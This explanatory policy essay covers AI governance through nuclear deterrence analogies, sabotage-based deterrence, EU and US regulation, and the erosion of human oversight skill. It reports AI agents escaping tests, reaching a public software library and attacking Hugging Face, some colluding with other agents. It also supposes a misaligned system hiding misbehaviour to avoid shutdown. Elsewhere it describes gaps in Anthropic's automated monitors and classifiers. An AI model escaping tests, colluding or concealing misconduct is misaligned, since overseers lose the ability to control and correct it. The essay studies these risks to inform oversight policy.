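The United States wants China in any new arms treaty. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China says the United States and Russia, with roughly 4,000 warheads each, should make cuts first. On 19 November, the three countries' leaders agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin. The three countries have also discussed a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

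Deterrence has continued since the treaty ended. The submarines are still at sea, and Washington and Moscow still follow many of their older measures against accidental war. Inspections evidently make deterrence safer but are not essential to it. The treaty's end is a worse sign for controlling AI by agreement than for deterrence, since these governments had five decades of practice and the weapons they were counting were large physical objects.

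### Deterring AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction in 2025. They assume that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps by developing weapons that cancel out nuclear deterrence. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin by secretly interfering with training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek sole control. The clearest trigger for sabotage they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

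Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would come before the harm, like American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, but the rival's project has to remain exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this condition is narrow. Security must be good enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, yet poor enough for a rival government to monitor the project and interfere. A project close to success might also use its own AI to defend itself, which would weaken the threat when it mattered most.

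Sabotage may not do enough damage to deter anyone. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that even the Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer whose training run is spoiled can go back to a saved version. If a state values world domination at 1,000 and a delay at −50, even guaranteed sabotage will not deter it as long as it expects to succeed eventually. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research institute add that a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. States could threaten to attack targets unrelated to AI, but this would make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival must spend money on protection instead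 of research.

Rivals may also fail to see the trigger. In 1949 American aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials still refused to believe it had happened, as the Modern War Institute recounts. AI progress leaves no comparable trace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost far less than its American rivals. A false alarm could start a war, for example if Washington believed that chips meant for an ordinary cloud-computing service were part of an attempt to build superintelligence.

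Some invented figures show how common that error could be. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 1,000 projects, of which 20 are dangerous, and classify 95% of each group correctly. They would flag 19 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of their targets would be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to check. They also deny that triggers have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, though no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a deterring state can tolerate a vague threshold only if it can see what its rival is doing. A recursion would be harder to notice than the failure of the American power grid, because it could begin inside a data centre that already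 runs AI day and night.

These objections make the proposal look like a way to buy time at some risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race because it would slow both sides, but warns of military escalation. MIRI would move the trigger much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could check this more easily, much as New START's inspectors counted missiles rather than judging intentions, but the earlier trigger would also delay AI's benefits. Governments would first have to want such limits. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other, and that AI's leading powers do not yet share a similar idea of stability.

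### A process with nobody to deter

Deterrence works on governments because they have something to lose, and it is not clear that a misaligned AI system does. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the others, so a threat to shut down one copy might have had little effect. A system that did value its survival might respond by hiding its misbehaviour more carefully.

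Gradual progress is difficult to deter even when the opponent is another state. Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, while AI's strategic value rises continuously with its performance. A rival can therefore advance in steps too small to justify a response, which MIRI calls "salami slicing". If AI made a country's researchers 3% more productive each month, their productivity would double in about two years, but no single month's gain would look like a reason to bomb a data centre.

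A state that moves towards superintelligence in small steps has chosen a goal, and a threat might change its mind. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody chooses the outcome, and there is no single decision by a company or ministry that a threat could stop. Even if the sabotage proposal worked perfectly, it would not affect this process, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services. People could lose their influence through those services even if every government were deterred from building a superintelligence.

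This part of AI risk differs in kind from nuclear war, because deterrence requires a decision to prevent and someone to threaten. A government could threaten its own companies with fines, but it would first have to define how much automation is too much. States that feared falling behind could also agree to slow down together and inspect one another. That would be arms control without deterrence to back it, and governments would have to accept it while AI was still making them richer.

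## Regulating one sector and regulating a general-purpose technology

Governments usually restrain companies through regulators, and most safety regulators oversee a single industry. An aviation authority, for example, oversees aircraft and the people who build, fly and repair them. Its staff spend their careers on one set of harms, and it can refuse to certify an aircraft, much as a nuclear regulator can refuse to license a reactor. Frontier models are used in every industry, so governments have to decide whether to regulate the models, their uses or both.

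### What a single sector makes possible

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets detailed standards for its structure, engines and controls. The aviation authority can write these standards because it knows what an airliner is for. It also has a register of every aircraft, so when investigators find a dangerous part, it can order all the owners to replace that part.

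Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and weather forecasts explain part of this 39-fold improvement. But the risk per boarding was still about 36 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, even though airlines everywhere fly many of the same aircraft types. This suggests oversight matters too, along with money and infrastructure.

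Regulation can fail even when it covers a single sector. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's staff do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Within days of the second crash, authorities grounded nearly 400 aircraft, and American regulators kept the model grounded for 20 months while Boeing corrected the design. Regulators could do this because they knew which aircraft had the flaw and where each one was.

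### One model in every sector

A developer that releases a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it. Drug regulators face a mild version of this problem. They approve a medicine for particular conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others, and David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses. This practice is tolerable largely because a trained doctor makes each decision. When people ask a chatbot about a dose, a debt or a custody dispute, most have no such expert to check the answer.

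Some harms also fall into gaps between regulators' powers. Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker sells it for, so a general assistant is normally not covered by the rules for medical devices, even if doctors consult it about patients. A health regulator can tell hospitals how to use the assistant but has no authority over how the developer trained it.

Finally, a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes how errors in a base model spread across sectors and through each round of adaptation, which makes the harm hard to trace. Cloud computing also serves every industry, but Tran notes that a cloud failure can usually be traced to an identifiable provider.

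Separate regulators may not notice such a flaw. Suppose that ten of them each receive about five complaints a month about AI products, for unrelated reasons, and a flaw in a shared model adds three more to each. Each regulator then gets about eight complaints, and at least eight would occur by chance in about 13% of months. Together they get about 80 instead of 50, and at least 80 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 months. The flaw is obvious only to someone who adds up the complaints and knows that the products share a model.

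### Electricity, chemicals and the internet

Societies have regulated technologies that cross sectors before, usually by writing some rules for the technology itself and others for its uses. Electricity's main hazards are shock and fire, which are much the same whether a wire powers a lamp or a factory machine. American engineers and insurers agreed on a national wiring code in 1897, while other rules covered the machines people plugged in. A circuit breaker cuts off excessive current whatever the current is used for. AI has few hazards that stay the same across uses, since the same request to find a flaw in a program can come from its owner or from a thief.

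Chemicals are a closer match. The European Union's chemicals law of 2006 arguably regulated a technology used in almost every sector before the EU's AI Act did, although The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* describes the AI Act as the first law to do so. Companies that make or import more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data. For larger quantities of hazardous substances, the supplier also assesses the known uses, and a customer with a different use must tell the supplier or carry out its own assessment. Separate laws cover toys, cosmetics and food packaging.

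The United States did worse with a weaker law. Its 1976 act left about 62,000 existing chemicals on sale without requiring tests, and in 1991 a court overturned most of a ban on asbestos because the regulator had not justified it well enough. PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, eventually reached the blood of nearly every American. They were used in pans, clothing and firefighting foam, so a regulator that oversaw only pans would have missed most of the exposure.

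Governments left the internet's technical standards to voluntary bodies of engineers and applied existing law to most of its uses. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted. Online business grew quickly, but for two decades few regulators were responsible for addressing harms caused by the platforms' design. In 2022 the EU required platforms with more than 45 million European users to assess the risks of such harms.

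Regulators cannot make approval of a general-purpose AI model depend on a full list of its uses. Chemicals regulators manage without such a list by making the supplier responsible for the substance and passing responsibility for new uses down the supply chain. For harms that someone can trace to a model or a use, AI risk therefore differs in degree rather than in kind.

### Europe's two sets of rules

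The AI Act follows this division. Its use-based rules put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" purposes such as hiring, lending and policing, while separate rules apply to general-purpose models whatever their use. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, but that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A hospital that buys an AI diagnostic device in 2027 will therefore have to rely on the rules for the underlying model and on ordinary medical-device law.

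Since 2 December 2026, a use-based rule in the EU has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This use was relatively easy to regulate because lawmakers could name it and hardly anyone defends it.

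The EU's rules for models require every provider to keep technical documents and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risks of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and issue fines, and the EU can cut off a company's access to its market, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) notes.

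So far, known enforcement of these rules has consisted mostly of questions. In late August the AI Office asked leading developers about security and outside testing. It also told more than 30 companies to provide the detailed summaries of training material they had not published and to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on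 a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a public software library. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports no penalty for this.

It is unclear whether the Act fully covers models still being tested. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, whom Soares interviewed, calls it "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say current rules leave out research, testing and development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The dispute matters because the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test. An aviation authority avoids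 this uncertainty by requiring permission for test flights as well.

The AI Office also has only about 125 staff. The American nuclear regulator had about 2,800 in 2024, in a country with fewer than 100 power reactors. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to European leaders that criticises basing the most demanding duties on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to have the ability to check claims about computing power and test results. Even testing a model can depend on another government. The EU took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls.

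### American states and the White House accord

In the United States, states have passed the main binding laws on frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, a small sum for companies of this size.

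California defines an incident narrowly, mostly requiring death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so it is doubtful whether it would qualify. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates an AI office within the state's financial regulator. Virkkunen told journalists that several American states were investigating the recent incidents, but ECO does not name them.

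President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, and the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

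The accord applies to models during training as well as after release, so it avoids the European dispute about testing. However, Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting very different standards. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Missing these dates would embarrass a company but would not lead to a fine.

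### Harm that crosses borders

When prevention fails, victims may want compensation. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. A patient harmed by following its bad advice can probably sue the local firm, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. To sue the developer, the patient would need a court with authority over it, a decision about which country's law applies, and evidence that the model caused the injury. The EU dropped a proposed law that would have made such claims easier. Its revised product liability law lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will, and Gori asks whether a developer whose agents escaped could use the same defence.

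Tran looks for remedies in other fields, such as the international schemes that compensated people injured by vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic without requiring proof of fault. Patients in countries with weak courts could claim, and manufacturers avoided lawsuits that might have slowed supply. A similar fund for AI would spare victims from having to prove fault, which is the hardest part of their case. But it is unclear who should pay for it. AI developers work mainly for private profit, so a publicly financed fund would make taxpayers cover the losses while developers kept the gains.

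The nuclear industry uses a layered alternative. Under a 1957 US law, private insurers covered the first part of the damage from an accident and the federal government covered more, up to a limit. Today, operators share the cost of a large accident at any plant through a pool of about $16 billion. There are about 95 reactors, so the share for each is about 1%. If six AI companies had a similar pool, each would owe about 17%, and a weakness common to their models could bring claims against several of them at once. Tran doesn't propose a specific scheme, and thinks rivalry between countries makes a binding international agreement difficult.

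Compensation works best for harms with an identifiable victim and a measurable loss. Tran argues that existing arrangements handle slow, diffuse harms worst, because governments and companies each have reason to leave others to bear them. Someone who has lost a little influence over the economy each year has no injury to show a court.

### Leaving AI to the existing regulators

Many experts would rather strengthen existing regulators than regulate models. An AI Frontiers critique of nuclear-style controls argues that national and international bodies already govern almost every area where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. It recommends building on institutions such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

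The argument for leaving AI to sector regulators is persuasive for ordinary harms. The same error rate might be acceptable in film recommendations and lethal in prescriptions, and a medicines regulator knows which errors kill patients. A new AI agency would have to learn medicine, banking and aviation from the beginning. Sector regulators can also act without settling whether a model is dangerous in general, as when a bank supervisor forbids banks to use it for lending.

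The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is not confined to one sector. Suppose an economy has 20 sectors of equal size, and one of them replaces half its workers with AI. The displaced workers are 2.5% of the workforce, and the other 19 sectors could absorb them by growing about 2.6%, so the sector's regulator could reasonably conclude that the change was safe. If all 20 regulators reach that conclusion at the same time, half the workforce is displaced and no sector is left to absorb them, even though no regulator made a mistake within its own sector.

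Regulating models does not close this gap either. The large-scale harms the Commission lists under the AI Act include loss of control and manipulation, but not the declining need for human labour. The White House accord concentrates on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that do not behave as intended. A model could meet all these requirements and still replace the workers on whom people's influence depends.

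Financial regulators had a similar blind spot before 2008, when they supervised banks one at a time. In 2010 the EU responded by creating the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the whole financial system and can issue warnings but not orders. Governments could set up a comparable body for AI, similar to the data-sharing network that Kasirzadeh proposes, to track how much work and decision-making had passed to AI in every sector. Measuring this would require no new science. But someone would still have to decide which decisions people should keep, and a parliament is better placed to do that than a safety regulator.

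## When the people who judge safety lose the ability to judge

If a parliament reserves some decisions for people rather than AI, it will need people who can still make them well. Other systems for managing risk also depend on human judgement. Reactor inspectors have to recognise cracked pipes, bank supervisors have to spot bad loans, and doctors have to notice reactions to drugs. Standards and licences set out what these people should look for and what they may do about it, but don't give them the skill to recognise it.

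Societies can lose the ability to judge safety when people stop doing the work that kept them skilled. Newcomers may never acquire it because a machine now does the tasks their predecessors learned from. A system may also become too fast or complicated for even a well-trained person to judge. Practice can restore faded skills and training can teach them to newcomers, but neither helps much with a system that nobody understands.

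The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described all three problems in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, yet automation has removed the routine work in which operators practised. Bainbridge warned that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual control, which later operators would not have. If a plant installs a computer because it works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

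### Evidence from cockpits and clinics

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The result is discouraging because overseeing AI depends on judgements like these, although the sample was small.

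Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which the amount of recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did.

The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points,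 so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations remain possible because the study was observational. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objections. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do most of their looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI did not improve detection, which makes it harder to see why doctors would come to depend on it.

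Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention after getting used to a machine that pointed things out. That would be no better for patients, but inattention should be quicker to correct than lost skill.

Older technologies give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. But these studies measured general abilities, and an overseer has to notice when a particular machine is wrong. A student who solves harder problems with a calculator may still fail to notice an answer that is ten times too large.

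There is less evidence about newcomers. In a randomised experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would catch up over a career. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry that people who rely on AI agents from the beginning may never gain the expertise to take over from them.

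### Laws that assume a capable overseer

Many governments rely on human oversight as a safeguard without checking that it works. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others let officials overrule the algorithm or require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research showed that people often accept bad advice and reject good advice, and Green concluded that they mostly cannot do what the policies require.

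He argued that such policies can even do harm, because the presence of an official makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Much of the research he drew on concerned simple tools such as risk scores, so oversight can fail even when the system is easy to understand and nobody has lost any skill.

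The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires organisations using these systems to assign competent, trained staff to do so. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how staff should stay competent once AI does the routine work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish taking over from a failed system, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Each is harder than the one before. Hospital staff who can manage during a computer failure may still miss a wrong diagnosis when the system is running normally.

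AI agents make oversight harder because they take many steps and keep asking for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading what they approve. Even experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Developers may also train later models on users' responses, so careless approvals could reinforce the mistakes that users missed.

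### How a better system can lead to more missed errors

Suppose a government agency uses AI to decide benefit claims, and officials review every decision. A few years later, the AI has improved and handles ten times as many claims, but the officials have become worse at spotting its mistakes. The figures are illustrative:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
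| AI's error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors that officials catch | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors missed | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Missed errors as a share of claims | 1.0% | 0.7% |

An individual claimant is safer, but the number of uncorrected errors has risen sevenfold. If the officials had kept their skill, they would have missed only 2,000 errors. The change may still be worthwhile, depending on who used to decide the other 900,000 claims. If people decided them and got 2% wrong, the AI has prevented nearly 12,000 errors a year.

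Officials used to correct 4% of decisions and now correct only 0.3%. The agency cannot tell from its records whether there are fewer errors or officials are catching a smaller share of them. A developer whose monitors report less misbehaviour has the same problem. If the agency assumes that officials still catch 80% of errors, it will estimate that they miss 750 a year, about a ninth of the true number.

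Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors among already verified cases and counting how many the reviewers find. With 200 planted errors, the agency could measure a detection rate of 30% to within about six percentage points. The test covers only the kinds of error the agency thought to plant, so it would reveal fading skill but not a new type of mistake that officials had never learned to recognise.

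### AI research with few human readers

AI companies face the same problem in their own laboratories, where AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it at level 5.

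Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant tendency to exaggerate cannot explain the rise, because it would have inflated February's figure too. But if agents now write more of the messages and documents, and overstate their own role in them, the index could rise faster than their real contribution.

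People see very little of this work directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand, for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a person each week, which works out to roughly one in every one to two million records.

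Those 50 may well be the right ones to read, but checking would take a lot of work. Suppose one unflagged record in 100,000 contains serious misconduct. Staff would have to read about 300,000 unflagged records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At five minutes per record, that would take about 13 people a year.

Companies also have a commercial reason to automate the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. Suppose writing code used to take 80% of the time on a project and reviewing it took 20%. If AI makes writing ten times faster, review takes 71% of the new total, so automating review becomes the obvious way to speed up further.

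*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check the work. It could also widen the gap if companies employ fewer researchers, or if those who remain no longer know the code well enough to notice errors. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers spend their time and to review how well their oversight has worked.

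Automated checks can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, a program that looks for dangerous content (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company then used another Claude model to search the stored conversations, and its staff found no successful misuse in the 62 flagged conversations they read. OpenAI has reported that its latest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor, which weakens one of the main ways people can still follow what a model is doing.

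Tests are another substitute for reading the work, but they become less useful as models master them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now master within months tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years. According to ai.rud.is, this has happened with Anthropic's best tests of automated research, and the company is now less sure of its judgement that the risk is low.

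### What outside experts could and could not judge

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this drawback but said that publishing the details could help other companies speed up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

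METR's work shows that outside experts can still correct a developer. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

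Secrecy is a familiar problem that governments can reduce by giving inspectors legal powers. A more worrying problem is that researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen the redacted evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret much of it, so more access would not have resolved their uncertainty.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Overseers do not need to match a system's abilities if they can recognise a good answer. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A simple program can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, even if no mathematician could have found the proof.

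This argument is strongest where AI has made the most progress. Margondai and colleagues report that AI has overtaken experts mainly on well-defined tasks with answers that people can check. On one set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% and the best model 39% in late 2023, and models overtook the experts about a year later. People kept an advantage on long projects and unfamiliar problems. But checking some kinds of work is harder than doing it. A programmer can take minutes to hide a flaw that a reviewer might not find in weeks. A research strategy or an economic policy may go years without producing a clear result to check.

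Another reply is that AI can help the evaluators. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, usually with AI assistance. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult questions outside their expertise and an unreliable chatbot to consult. People using the chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. But Margondai and colleagues conclude from broader evidence, including an analysis of 106 experiments, that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems.

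AI assistance could also work in a chain, with people checking one model, which helps them check a more capable one, and so on. If each link independently has a 95% chance of being sound, a chain of ten has about a 60% chance. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on safety problems. They could do far more checking than people can, but someone still has to judge whether their findings are correct. Having another model judge the findings helps less if the two models share weaknesses.

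Employers may preserve some expertise because it is profitable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject. This gives companies a reason to keep employing people who know what to ask for, though those people might not be able to find a subtle mistake in the result.

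### Keeping human skill in reserve

Gan and Gan propose treating human checking skill as a reserve that an organisation has to maintain before it is needed. Their model organisation has an automated checker that sometimes fails, and it decides how much practice and training to pay for. As the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation cuts practice. It does this even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of its errors. The results are simulations:

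| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Averaged over time, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. But while the checker is down, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. The first organisation's choice is sensible if only the average matters, but a regulator concerned about disasters might set a minimum detection rate during outages. Requiring that organisation to detect at least half of all errors at all times would raise its costs by about 15%.

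Training people after the checker fails would be too late. If skill declines by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³). The organisation can also have reviewers flag work more readily during an outage. Accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% would raise initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, but it would also cause many unnecessary delays.

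Some regulators already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence, and they take an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Voluntary measures are less reliable. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to tell how often pilots did so.

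Similar rules would suit hospitals, benefit offices and software companies, since their staff can practise on past cases with known answers. These rules would offer less protection against a strategic AI system. Gan and Gan assume that errors do not depend on the state of the defences, but an attacker would strike just after the checker failed. They also assume that a trained person can recognise the error, which practice cannot guarantee if the system's work has moved beyond human understanding.

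### Whether other regimes lost their evaluators

Using nuclear reactors does not weaken inspectors' skills, because the reactors do not take over the inspectors' work. But nuclear organisations have lost expertise in other ways. In the 2000s, the United States discovered that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in one of its warheads. Production had stopped years earlier, records were poor and most of the staff had left. Engineers eventually recovered the method, partly because they could compare their results with existing material.

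Financial supervisors came closer to handing over their judgement when they let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own risk models. But the models did not determine whether borrowers repaid their loans. When borrowers defaulted, the losses showed where the models were wrong, and supervisors could still understand why.

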